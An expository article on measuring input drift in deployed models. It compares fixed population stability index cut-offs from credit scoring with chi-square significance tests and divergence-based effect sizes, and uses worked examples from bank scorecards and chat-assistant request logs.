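# The population stability index, significance tests and effect sizes for detecting input drift in AI systems with large logs

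## Input drift and how it is measured

Input drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs that reach a deployed model. It can occur when a bank applies a lending model built on one year's applicants to the next year's, or when users send a chat assistant a different mix of requests from the one it was tuned on. The term applies whether or not the model's accuracy also changes.

Operators look for input drift by comparing recent records with older ones. They watch inputs largely because each request is logged on arrival, while the outcome that would show whether the model handled it well comes months later or not at all. Old and new records almost always differ somewhat, so the hard part is deciding when a difference calls for action. Bankers, statisticians and machine-learning engineers use different rules for this, which give the most divergent results when a log holds millions of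 records.

### The credit scorecard

Banks have long dealt with input drift in credit scoring. A credit scorecard is a model that estimates how likely a customer is to default. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts build one. They start from the records of past customers, which include attributes such as income at the time of the application and whether the customer later defaulted. They divide each attribute into groups, such as ranges of income, and fit a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each group then gets a score. The model adds up a new applicant's scores and converts the total, the credit score, into a probability of default, which the bank uses to decide whether to lend and at what price.

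Default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5 percent, it should see about five defaults, but it has to wait a year to count them. In the meantime, it can check whether current applicants resemble the people whose records the analysts used to build the scorecard.

### The monitoring loop

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and splits monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. For a scorecard, the risk team defines what it will compare (for example, this month's income distribution against the one at development) and how large a difference requires someone to act. The bank's systems collect the month's applications. A program computes the differences and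 alerts the team if one is too large. An analyst looks for the cause and, if necessary, the bank responds by rebuilding or retiring the scorecard.

Naveed and colleagues found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the configuring and investigating. The disagreement about input drift is about configuration. The same computed difference can lead to opposite decisions under a different reference or cut-off. The review also lists excessive sensitivity at production scale among the problems that existing tools have not solved.

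A recommender system follows the same loop with far more rows. Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company, bases its live recommendations on a table of about 137.5 million rows. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) explains that feedback on its predictions, such as an occasional return notice or a moderator's approval, arrives slowly or never, so engineers compare current data with a reference sample instead. The paper's benchmark adds artificial drift to the real table and compares each successive stretch of current records with a fixed reference in the same way.

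Requests to a chat assistant are free text with no ready-made columns to compare, so someone has to sort them into categories first. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model assign each message in a sample of about 1.1 million conversations to one of 24 categories, which they merged into seven topics. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the share of writing requests fell from 36 to 24 percent and the share of information-seeking rose from 14 to 24 percent, while practical guidance stayed near 29 percent. The study was economic research, not model monitoring, but a monitor would need the same procedure. OpenAI now updates the series regularly in its *Signals individual data*.

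An operator can also let software form the groups. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that clusters similar requests and measures the distance between the current batch's cluster shares and those of the preceding window. If the distance exceeds a threshold, set to 0.05 by default, the system redraws the clusters. The paper leaves testing this rule on production traffic to later work, so it doesn't establish that 0.05 is a suitable threshold for that traffic.

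The amount of drift measured depends on which older records serve as the reference. In its March report on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 percent of conversations in three months, while personal use had risen from 35 to 42 percent. Coursework fell partly because students in some countries were on winter break. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found that personal use was around 35 percent on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An operator who compared Saturdays with a weekday reference would find drift every week. Operators also cause drift themselves. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests began rising when a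 new image tool was released, and reached 7.8 percent of messages.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

A bank's losses on new loans can rise because the mix of applicants changes or because one group starts to default more often. Suppose salaried applicants default at a rate of 2 percent and self-employed applicants at 8 percent, and the scorecard predicts both rates correctly. If 80 of every 100 applicants are salaried, the overall default rate is 3.2 percent. If that number falls to 60, the overall rate rises to 4.4 percent, although the scorecard's prediction for each group is still correct. This change in the mix is input drift. If the mix instead stays at 80 to 20 and a recession raises the salaried default rate to 5 percent, the overall rate rises to 5.6 percent. The scorecard then underestimates the default rate for salaried applicants, who are four-fifths of the total, but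 comparing inputs would not detect the change.

If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, the new mix of applicants changes P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and the recession changes P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the standard names, which are covariate shift when only P(X) changes and concept drift when only P(Y|X) changes. Input drift is a looser term than covariate shift because it assumes nothing about P(Y|X). In a real recession, P(X) and P(Y|X) would probably both change. Engineers often prefer the term "feature drift" for the change in inputs, as in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), which also distinguishes prediction drift, a change in the distribution of the model's outputs.

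Operators mostly monitor what they can see immediately. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, feature drift is among the most commonly monitored properties. Monitoring of concept drift, which operators can't establish without knowing outcomes, is described in only two of the 94 sources.

Inputs can also appear to drift because the measurement has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and runs a check on everybody for marketing purposes, every potential customer gains an enquiry without becoming riskier. An AI assistant's operator could have the same problem after replacing the classifier that sorts requests. The share of inputs in each category isn't enough to distinguish a change in measurement from a real change in the population, so someone has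 to investigate the cause.

### The statistical vocabulary

In all three systems, the operator compares a reference sample with a current sample. The reference sample contains the records used as the standard, usually from development or a stable period, and the current sample contains the records from the period under review. Before comparing them, the operator sorts the inputs into bins, which are categories or ranges of values, such as request types or income bands. This reduces each sample to a list showing the share of its records in each bin.

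Chance alone will make the two lists differ. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used a similarity score from 0 to 1 to compare sets of 1,000 prompts from real chat logs. Pairs of sets from different periods averaged 0.54. Pairs drawn at random from the same pool, where there was no shift, still scored 0.96 rather than 1.

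Statisticians therefore begin with the hypothesis of no change. In the notation of du Pisanie and colleagues it reads

p_j = q_j for every bin j,

where q_j is the share of bin j in the reference and p_j is its share in the population that now produces the records. Nobody observes p_j. The operator sees only the share in the current sample, which misses p_j by some random amount, and the miss tends to shrink as the sample grows. Their notation takes the reference shares as exact. Pullu and colleagues treat the reference as a sample too, with a random error of its own, and the distinction matters when the reference is small.

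The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. A computer can estimate it by simulation. If the current sample has m records, the program draws m simulated records at random according to the reference shares, computes the difference between the simulated sample and the reference using the operator's chosen measure, and repeats this many thousands of times. The estimated p-value is the fraction of simulated differences that equal or exceed the real one. If it is tiny, chance is a poor explanation for the real difference. People often misread the p-value as the probability that nothing has changed.

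An operator who flags every p-value below 0.05 will, on average, raise a false alarm in about five of every hundred checks when the distribution has not changed. Power is the probability that a test flags a real change of a given size, and it grows with the number of records. If one bin's share rose from 50 to 52 percent, a test on 200 records would usually miss the change, while a test on 200,000 would almost never miss it.

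An effect size measures how large a difference is, using a formula that does not include the number of records. The simplest is the difference between two shares in percentage points. A small effect can have a tiny p-value. In Anthropic's March report, for example, the average schooling needed to understand users' messages fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. The report describes the change as slight and gives it a p-value below 0.001, from samples of about a million conversations.

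Statistics alone cannot determine whether a change of a third of a year of schooling matters. An operator can decide this in advance by setting a tolerance, the largest change they will accept. A negligible change is a real change too small to justify action. A flag for a negligible change is unwelcome, but it is not a false alarm, because the distribution did change. Much of the argument about large logs mistakenly treats these flags as false alarms.

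### Four types of request

Suppose the operator of a chat assistant sorts incoming requests into four types and compares each type's share of a current sample with its share of a reference sample.

| Type of request | Reference share | Current share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40% | 42% |
| Questions of fact | 30% | 29% |
| Programming | 20% | 19% |
| Everything else | 10% | 10% |

It is unclear whether a shift of two percentage points calls for action. It looks small compared with the swing in Claude's traffic between a Wednesday and a Saturday, but at ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, about 2.6 billion messages a day according to Chatterji and colleagues, it would amount to more than 50 million messages a day. The table also omits the number of requests used to calculate the percentages, and people disagree about whether the operator needs to know it.

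Many banks would compute the population stability index (PSI) and act if it passed a fixed cut-off such as 0.10 or 0.25. The PSI multiplies each bin's change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares and adds up the results. Defenders of significance tests would ask for the number of requests and act if chance could not easily explain a difference this large in a sample of that size. Those who prefer effect sizes would ignore the number of requests and act only if the difference were large on a scale that means the same for any log. Others would have the operator set a tolerance before looking at the data and act if the evidence showed that the change exceeded it.

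All four are open to the objection that inputs are the wrong thing to monitor, because a model can fail while its inputs remain stable and perform well while they change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tracks a model's errors, using a small number of human labels. In the simulations of *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the proportion of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without outcomes gave a reliable signal.

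## The case for fixed population stability cut-offs

To apply the banks' rule to the chat assistant's four types of request, the operator needs only the two columns of percentages. If q_j is the share of bin j in the reference sample and P_j is its share in the current sample, the population stability index is

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j),

where the sum runs over all bins and ln is the natural logarithm. When a bin gains share, the difference and the logarithm are both positive. When it loses share, both are negative. The product is positive either way, so a gain in one bin never cancels a loss in another.

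Writing rose from 40 to 42 percent of requests, which contributes 0.02 × ln(0.42/0.40), or about 0.00098. Questions of fact contribute 0.00034 and programming contributes 0.00051. The remaining type's share did not change, so it contributes nothing. The total is about 0.0018, less than a fiftieth of the lower cut-off of 0.10, so a bank that follows the usual rule would do nothing.

The PSI formula comes from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current sample from the reference is Σ P_j ln(P_j / q_j), the average over current records of the log ratio of their bin's current share to its reference share. Swapping the samples gives Σ q_j ln(q_j / P_j), which is generally a different value. Because ln(q_j / P_j) = −ln(P_j / q_j), adding the two divergences gives the PSI. In the example, they are 0.000915 and 0.000913. Statisticians call the sum the Jeffreys divergence, and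 *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1948 book by Harold Jeffreys. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (Du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) describes the PSI as the asymmetric divergence, but the formula it prints is the symmetric sum.

### How the cut-offs spread

Potgieter and colleagues found no reference to the index earlier than E. M. Lewis's 1994 textbook *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, which also named it. Lewis introduced the cut-offs in an example where the bank need not act on a PSI below 0.10 but should investigate a value between 0.10 and 0.25, and where a value above 0.25 indicated a change that might require a new model. Lewis did not tie these cut-offs to an error rate or a defined size of shift.

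Naeem Siddiqi's textbooks spread the rule further. In 2020, du Pisanie and Visagie credited it to Siddiqi's *Credit Risk Scorecards* of 2006 rather than to Lewis. The second edition, *Intelligent Credit Scoring*, is the main basis for Ketchbrook Analytics' *Ongoing Monitoring*, a guide to a scorecard software package that includes a PSI calculation.

The rule also spread by word of mouth. Pruitt's *The Applied Use of Population Stability Index (PSI) in SAS® Enterprise Miner™* (2010) describes how it reached PREMIER Bankcard, a credit card company. Federal Reserve examiners visiting in 2009 asked how the company checked that the components of its models were stable. A colleague of Pruitt's took the question to an instructor at the software company SAS, who supplied a program for the PSI. The colleague had already found the cut-offs 0.1 and 0.25, and the instructor said they "sound like what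 I usually hear."

The cut-offs have varied less than the actions attached to them. PREMIER's version requires no action up to 0.25 and an investigation above it, whereas Lewis wanted an investigation from 0.10. Du Pisanie and Visagie take the rule to mean that a model is no longer valid at 0.25. Minitab's documentation for its statistics package, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, puts severe drift at 0.2. Machine-learning engineers have since adopted the index for their own models, according to *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?*, a glossary entry from Arize, which sells monitoring software. Because these versions differ, two operators who both say they follow the standard PSI rule may respond differently to a value of 0.22.

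### What bank supervisors require

US supervisors expect banks to monitor their models but let them choose the measure and cut-off. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) is a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for examiners of credit card lenders, with text dating from March 2007. It mentions the PSI as a tool that banks sometimes use in validation, without giving a cut-off. According to the chapter, examiners generally don't need to know the specifics of such tests, but they should expect managers to be able to explain the tools they use. The FDIC considers sound judgment just as important as the technique.

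In April 2026, three US agencies replaced the 2011 general guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. The performance thresholds it mentions are the bank's own. The guidance contains no prescriptive requirements, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

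The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it has no drift rule for a bank's chat assistant. The OCC said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI.

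European supervisors are more specific about the process. In its guide to internal models, which banks use to calculate the capital they must hold, the European Central Bank (ECB) expects an initial validation and then one every year. The guide's general principles for validation contain no PSI cut-off (ECB, 2026). The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) make stability one of four areas on which banks report for models of default, alongside the rating process, predictive ability and the ranking of customers by risk.

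Yurdakul (2018) notes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that a high PSI may lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve. This gives banks a reason to monitor PSI, but the cut-offs themselves are based on convention.

### How much change a PSI of 0.10 represents

If ten bins each held 10 percent of the reference sample, and five rise to about 13.1 percent while the other five fall to about 6.9 percent, the PSI is 0.10. In net terms, about one record in six has moved to a different bin. For the PSI to reach 0.25 in the same way, five bins would have to rise to 14.8 percent and five fall to 5.2 percent, a net move of about one record in four.

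A change concentrated in a few bins reaches the cut-off with fewer records moved. If one bin falls from 10 to 3.5 percent, another rises from 10 to 16.5 percent and the other eight do not change, the PSI is again 0.10, although only about one record in fifteen has moved. This happens because the logarithm gives extra weight to a bin that loses most of its share.

Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell and information-seeking rose in ChatGPT messages over a year. These two changes alone contribute about 0.10 to the PSI, so a year of change in what hundreds of millions of people ask for would just reach the level at which Lewis advised a closer look. The weekend rise in personal use of Claude yields about 0.09 if the operator has only two bins, personal use and everything else. By these standards 0.10 is a large change, and an operator who waits for 0.25 will act only on a very large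 one.

### Why banks keep the cut-offs

A large bank may have dozens of models, each with many inputs, and someone has to decide every month which of them an analyst should examine. The PSI turns each comparison into one number on one scale. Folpmers (2021), in *Probability of Default*, recommends it to risk managers as an easy-to-use diagnostic, while acknowledging its flaws. The PSI also works on inputs with no natural order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of how a customer applied for credit, which could be in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. The PSI needs only the share of each channel, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare distributions, requires ordered bins.

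The PSI also helps to find the cause of a shift. Pruitt describes computing it for the credit score first and then, if it is too high, for each variable in the score. Often a single variable is responsible, perhaps because someone began to record household income as a range instead of an exact figure.

Fixed cut-offs also help when people in an organisation disagree about bad news. Du Pisanie and Visagie point out that scorecards are expensive and slow to build, so managers have an incentive to explain away evidence against their current one. If the bank agreed years ago that 0.25 triggers a review, nobody can change the cut-off after seeing the result. A high cut-off also makes sense when the remedy is expensive. The cut-offs are close to the psychologist Jacob Cohen's benchmarks for medium and large effects, which gives them some support that Lewis did not claim.

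The best evidence for the rule comes from two of its critics, Du Pisanie and Visagie, who simulated samples from an unchanged population using ten equal bins. In a million simulations at each sample size (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million), the PSI never reached 0.10, let alone 0.25. They objected that the analyst could not control the false alarm rate, since it was effectively zero. A bank with a large log could reasonably answer that it wants a rate of zero, provided the rule still detects the changes it cares about.

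Pruitt's example compares about 3.09 million reference records with 3.07 million current ones in ten score ranges. Two ranges each fell from 10 percent of the records to just under 8 percent. The published shares give a PSI of about 0.013, so no action is needed under PREMIER's rule. The net movement was about 4 percent, or roughly 130,000 records. That is far more than chance could explain, but a risk manager would understandably not want to rebuild a model over it.

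### Noise in small samples

Fixed cut-offs work much less well with few records, because chance inflates the index. When two shares are close, ln(P_j / q_j) is approximately (P_j − q_j) / q_j, so each term of the PSI is approximately (P_j − q_j)² / q_j. Suppose that the reference sample has n records, the current sample has m, all of them are independent and nothing has changed. The squared difference between the two shares of bin j will then average q_j(1 − q_j)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by q_j and adding up B bins gives

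expected PSI ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m).

With ten bins and 100 records on each side, the expected PSI is 9 × 0.02, or 0.18. A stable input would therefore usually fall in the band that calls for investigation, or above it. With a million records on each side, the expected value is 0.000018, and almost any PSI large enough to notice reflects a real difference between the samples. The formula slightly underestimates the expected PSI in small samples. In simulations with five bins, Potgieter and colleagues found averages up to 8 percent above the theoretical value.

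The formula also takes into account the sample sizes, which the table of four request types left out. With four bins and about 3,300 requests on each side, chance alone would produce an average PSI of 0.0018, the value in the example, so the operator would have no reason to think that users had changed. With a million requests on each side, 0.0018 would be 300 times the average expected from chance. The fixed rule gives the same result in both cases, which is harmless here because the change is small whether or not it is real.

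The expected PSI falls as samples grow if nothing has changed, and if something has changed, the PSI settles toward its true value, usually from above. A higher threshold therefore makes sense for an operator with fewer records. Minitab has this backwards. It states in its documentation that the PSI "tends to increase as sample sizes increase" and suggests that larger thresholds may suit a process with hundreds of observations per period. The confusion may come from the PSI multiplied by the number of records, which is used in significance tests and does grow with sample size when there is a real change.

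Small samples are common even in banking. Potgieter and colleagues cite risk reports from three South African banking groups, which include portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. In one of their examples, the bank expected ten borrowers in each of five risk categories and observed 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14, for a PSI of 0.227. In another, it observed 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14, for a PSI of 0.310. Moving one borrower from the first category to the second was enough to push the PSI past the cut-off for rebuilding the model.

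### How often fixed cut-offs call for a rebuild

Potgieter and colleagues also measured how often chance raises the PSI to the 0.25 cut-off. They treated the reference shares as exact and equal, and drew a million simulated current samples for each setting. They left the population unchanged in half of the settings and altered it in the rest so that its true PSI, the value an unlimited sample would give, was 0.1.

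| Records in current sample | No change, 5 bins | No change, 10 bins | True PSI 0.1, 5 bins | True PSI 0.1, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 records and ten bins, a bank that followed the rule would rebuild a sound model in nearly a quarter of its checks. Because the reference is exact, the 1/n term in the noise formula disappears and the expected PSI is 9/50, or 0.18, so ordinary sampling variation is enough to reach 0.25. Five bins reduce the expected PSI to 0.08 and the rate of unnecessary rebuilds to about one in 44 checks.

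Potgieter and colleagues see the opposite fault at 500 records, where the rule almost never calls for a rebuild despite a moderate shift. This part of their criticism is weaker, because Lewis reserved 0.25 for changes much larger than 0.1, and a rule that rarely calls for a rebuild at a true PSI of 0.1 is working as intended. A true PSI of 0.1 should prompt an investigation, and at 500 records and ten bins it usually would, since the observed PSI would average about 0.12 and usually pass the 0.10 cut-off. By the same reasoning, the error in the table's last column is at the top, where a shift that deserves an investigation triggers a rebuild more than half the time.

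The remaining objection is that the cut-offs are too high. Potgieter and colleagues report a case with 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, where two categories held 150 and 170 borrowers instead of the expected 500 each. The PSI was 0.106, barely enough to call for an investigation. In another case of the same size, many categories were off by 10 to 20 percent, and the PSI was only 0.014. Their own statistic, which tests against a stated tolerance, classed both cases as grounds for a rebuild. Whether the fixed cut-offs missed a problem depends on how much change the bank can accept, which a simulation cannot determine.

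The fixed cut-off gives false alarms in small samples because of arithmetic. Whether it is too insensitive in large samples depends on what counts as a large change. A bank could prevent the false alarms by lowering the cut-off as the sample grows, as defenders of significance tests propose, but this would bring back the flags for small changes in large logs that the fixed rule avoids.

### The choice of bins

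PSI values are comparable across models only if the models use similar bins. With 100 records in each sample, moving from ten bins to twenty raises the expected PSI under no change from 0.18 to 0.38, which is well above the cut-off for rebuilding a model. In large samples that noise disappears, but the bins still determine which changes the PSI can detect.

Du Pisanie and Visagie illustrate this with ten bins whose shares start at 10 percent and move alternately to 5 and 15 percent. The PSI is 0.275. If the analyst merges each pair of neighbouring bins, every new bin holds 20 percent before and after, and the PSI is 0. Merging bins never raises the index, so an analyst who wanted to report little drift could choose coarse bins.

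Using ten bins is itself a fairly arbitrary convention. The SAS instructor who wrote PREMIER's first program chose ten "just because I like the word 'decile'" and mentioned that people often use twenty. Minitab sorts the baseline records into ranges that each hold about 10 percent, keeps identical values together, and merges the last range into the one before it if it is less than half the intended size. It then sorts the current records into the same ranges. Keeping the ranges fixed matters because redrawing them each month so that each held 10 percent of the new records would force the shares to match.

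For a scorecard, the natural bins are the groups that the model already uses, since a customer's score changes only when the customer moves from one group to another. Du Pisanie and colleagues base their main indicator on these groups but advise checking the ungrouped data as well, for early signs of a change that hasn't yet crossed a boundary. Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, constructs a version of the index that needs no bins. Tom also criticises the ordinary PSI for ignoring the order of the bins. If 5 percent of applicants move from one bin to another, the index is the same whether the bins are neighbours or lie at opposite ends of the income scale. Folpmers objects that the PSI also ignores how risky each bin is.

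### Empty bins

Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that the PSI is infinite if a bin has records in one sample and none in the other, because the formula then involves the logarithm of zero or a division by zero. This happens easily with few records or many categories. It also happens when a new category appears, such as a type of request that users could not make before the operator released a tool for it.

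Analysts can get a finite number by leaving an empty bin out of the sum, as Potgieter and colleagues do when the current sample has no records in it. They can also merge the bin with a neighbour or replace the zero with a small share. These methods can give very different results, for example when one of ten equal bins empties and its records spread evenly over the other nine.

| Treatment of the empty bin | PSI |
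|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.01 |
| Merge it with a neighbour | 0.06 |
| Replace zero with 0.1 percent | 0.47 |
| Replace zero with 0.01 percent | 0.70 |

A category that held a tenth of the customers is now empty, and whether the bank does nothing or considers a new model depends on how the software handles zeros. Another common remedy, adding half a record to every bin, makes the result depend on sample size. In this example, the PSI would be about 0.54 with 1,000 current records and 1.23 with a million. This is one of the few situations in which the index rises with sample size.

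The choice of replacement share hardly matters for a rare category. If a bin that held 0.1 percent of the reference sample empties, replacing the zero with 0.01 percent adds only about 0.002 to the PSI. A small replacement share is therefore a sensible default, as long as the operator fixes it in advance and uses the same one for every model. The operator should get a separate alert when a common category empties or a new one appears, because the size of the PSI then reflects the replacement share more than it reflects the users.

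## The case for significance tests that account for sample size

Unlike a fixed PSI cut-off, a significance test accounts for the number of records. This matters because chance can easily move a bin's share from 40 to 42 percent in a few hundred requests, but hardly ever in a hundred thousand. The operator chooses an acceptable false alarm rate in advance, typically 5 percent of checks, and the numbers of records and bins then determine the threshold.

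### Three test statistics

Suppose the percentages for the chat assistant's four request types came from 10,000 requests in each sample. The reference sample then has 4,000 writing requests and the current sample has 4,200. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of writing's share would be the pooled one, 41 percent, and each sample should have about 4,100. Pearson's chi-square statistic compares the observed counts O with these expected counts E:

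X² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where the sum runs over every bin in both samples. Writing contributes 100²/4,100 twice, or about 4.9. Programming adds 2.6 and questions of fact add 1.7, for a total of about 9.1.

The likelihood-ratio statistic, G, uses the same counts:

G = 2 Σ O × ln(O / E).

It measures how much better separate shares for each sample fit the data than pooled shares do. Here it is also about 9.1.

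When the samples are large and the input distribution has not changed, both statistics approximately follow a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of variables is its degrees of freedom. Four bins give three degrees of freedom, because three shares determine the fourth. With three degrees of freedom, the sum exceeds 7.81 only 5 percent of the time, so 9.1 is significant at the 5 percent level, with a p-value of 0.027.

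Both statistics stay finite when a bin is empty in only one sample, because the expected counts are computed from both samples combined. When one of ten equal bins emptied and its records spread over the rest, the PSI ranged from 0.01 to 0.70 depending on how the software handled the zero. With 1,000 records in each sample, Pearson's statistic for the same change is about 105, against a threshold of 16.9, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a share to replace the zero.

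The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic suits values that have an order, such as income. For every income level, the analyst computes the share of each sample at or below it, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. It needs no bins and is good at detecting a shift in one direction. Suppose ten bins each hold 10 percent of the data, then five fall to 5 percent and five rise to 15 percent. The largest gap is 25 percentage points if the five lowest bins fall and the five highest rise, but only 5 points if falls and rises alternate. The PSI is 0.275 in both cases.

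When the categories have no natural order, the gap depends on how the operator lists them. If the operator lists writing first, then factual questions, programming and everything else, the largest gap is 2 points. Moving factual questions to the top cuts it to 1 point, although the users' behaviour is the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues left the test out of their numerical comparisons partly for this reason.

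### The PSI as a test

Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, who supervised Yurdakul's 2018 dissertation, showed how the PSI varies by chance. If the reference sample has n records, the current sample has m and nothing has changed, then in large samples

PSI × nm/(n + m)

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins.

This follows from the squared-difference approximation used to derive the expected PSI under no change. Multiplying by nm/(n + m) puts the squared differences on the same scale as Pearson's statistic.

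The PSI for the four request types is about 0.00183. With n requests in each sample, nm/(n + m) is n/2, so the difference becomes significant when 0.00183 × n/2 exceeds 7.81, at about 8,600 requests per sample.

| Requests in each sample | PSI × nm/(n + m) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 4.6 | 0.21 |
| 8,600 | 7.9 | 0.049 |
| 20,000 | 18.3 | 0.0004 |

The operator can also use this result to compute a PSI threshold for each sample size. With ten bins and a 5 percent significance level, the threshold is 0.338 for 100 records in each sample and 0.034 for 1,000. The traditional threshold of 0.25 matches a 5 percent test only at about 135 records in each sample, and the threshold of 0.10 only at about 340.

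Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, checked the theory by simulation. In 10,000 pairs of samples with no drift, using ten bins and 500 records per sample, the average PSI was 0.0183, compared with a predicted 0.0180. The test's false alarm rate was 5.6 percent with 200 records per sample, and between 3.9 and 5.4 percent when both samples had at least 400. They recommend at least 400 records in the smaller sample and at least five expected records in every bin. With fewer records, an analyst can use a permutation test, which pools the records, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a PSI as large as the observed one.

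They also shifted a normal distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation. The PSI test flagged this shift in 32 percent of trials with 200 records in each sample and in 96 percent with 1,000. The true PSI of such a shift is at most 0.0625, so a bank that acted only when the PSI reached 0.10 would ignore it even with unlimited records.

### When the reference is also a sample

The factor nm/(n + m) accounts for random variation in both samples. If the operator knows the reference shares exactly, only the current sample varies and the factor becomes m. Using m when the reference is itself a sample makes the statistic too large by a factor of 1 + m/n.

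Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, measured the effect of this mistake. The paper extends Yurdakul and Naranjo's theory to other measures of difference and to populations that have changed. For each setting, Ba drew 10,000 pairs of samples. The settings covered three, five and ten categories, from 100 to 5,000 records a side, significance levels of 5 and 10 percent, and several sizes of drift. With five categories, no change and a 5 percent level, the PSI test gave these false alarm rates:

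| Records in each sample | Two-sample formula | One-sample formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% | 33.4% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 31.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 31.6% |

The G test's results matched those of the two-sample test, and at 5,000 records a side both had a false alarm rate of 4.9 percent. Applying the one-sample formula to two equal samples doubles the statistic, so the operator flags drift whenever the correct statistic exceeds half the proper threshold. In theory, this produces false alarms 31.5 percent of the time.

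The size of the error depends on the ratio of the two sample sizes, so collecting more records does not fix it. With five categories and a reference sample ten times as large as the current one, the false alarm rate is about 7 percent. It rises to about 93 percent if an operator compares a development sample of 10,000 requests with a current log of 100,000. This formula may be the cause of some complaints that tests are oversensitive on large logs.

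Even careful authors treat a reference sample as exact, although it is also subject to chance. Ba does so in a worked example with 20,000 historical prompts and a weekly sample of 3,000, which raises the false alarm rate from 5 to about 8 percent. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, and report a p-value of 0.15 percent. Allowing for chance in both samples gives about 2.5 percent, which is significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level.

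Ba's simulations of the false alarm rate use at most 5,000 records in each sample and assume that records are independent. The size limit matters little for false alarms, since the chi-square approximation improves as counts grow, although at a million records the test will also flag changes too small to act on. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because one user may send many similar requests.

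### The size and location of a change

A p-value does not measure the size of a change, but Ba's theory for populations that have changed provides an estimate of size with a margin of error. The estimate is one of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences that add up to the PSI, D = Σ q_j ln(q_j / P_j), with q_j and P_j again the reference and current shares of bin j. If there has been a change, D varies around its true value in a roughly normal way, with standard error

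√(V₁/n + V₂/m),

where V₁ is the variance of ln(q_j / P_j) across the reference records and V₂ is the variance of q_j / P_j across the current ones.

Ba applies this to a simulated banking chatbot with 5,000 requests in each of two weeks.

| Type of request | Last week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 25% | 33% |
| Block card | 22% | 22% |
| Transfer | 20% | 18% |
| Billing | 18% | 15% |
| Other | 15% | 12% |

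D is 0.018 with a standard error of 0.0037, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.025. Ba classes this as a small drift.

The operator still needs the G test or the PSI test to decide whether anything has changed. Under no change, D and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, overlook this. They propose a standard error for the PSI,

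√( Σ (P_j − q_j)² × (1/a_j + 1/b_j) ),

where a_j and b_j are the numbers of records in bin j in the two samples. They then divide the PSI by this standard error and treat the ratio as a standard normal variable under the hypothesis of no change.

When nothing has changed, their ratio is approximately the square root of PSI × nm/(n + m). Flagging a ratio above 1.96 therefore amounts to flagging a chi-square variable above 3.84, which is the right threshold only for two bins. The false alarm rate would be about 43 percent with five bins and about 92 percent with ten.

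Their standard error is also too small for describing a real change, because it treats the differences P_j − q_j as fixed, although they also vary by chance. For the chatbot, it is 0.0038, while Ba's theory gives 0.0076. The chatbot's PSI is about 0.036, and the interval based on the larger standard error runs from about 0.021 to 0.051.

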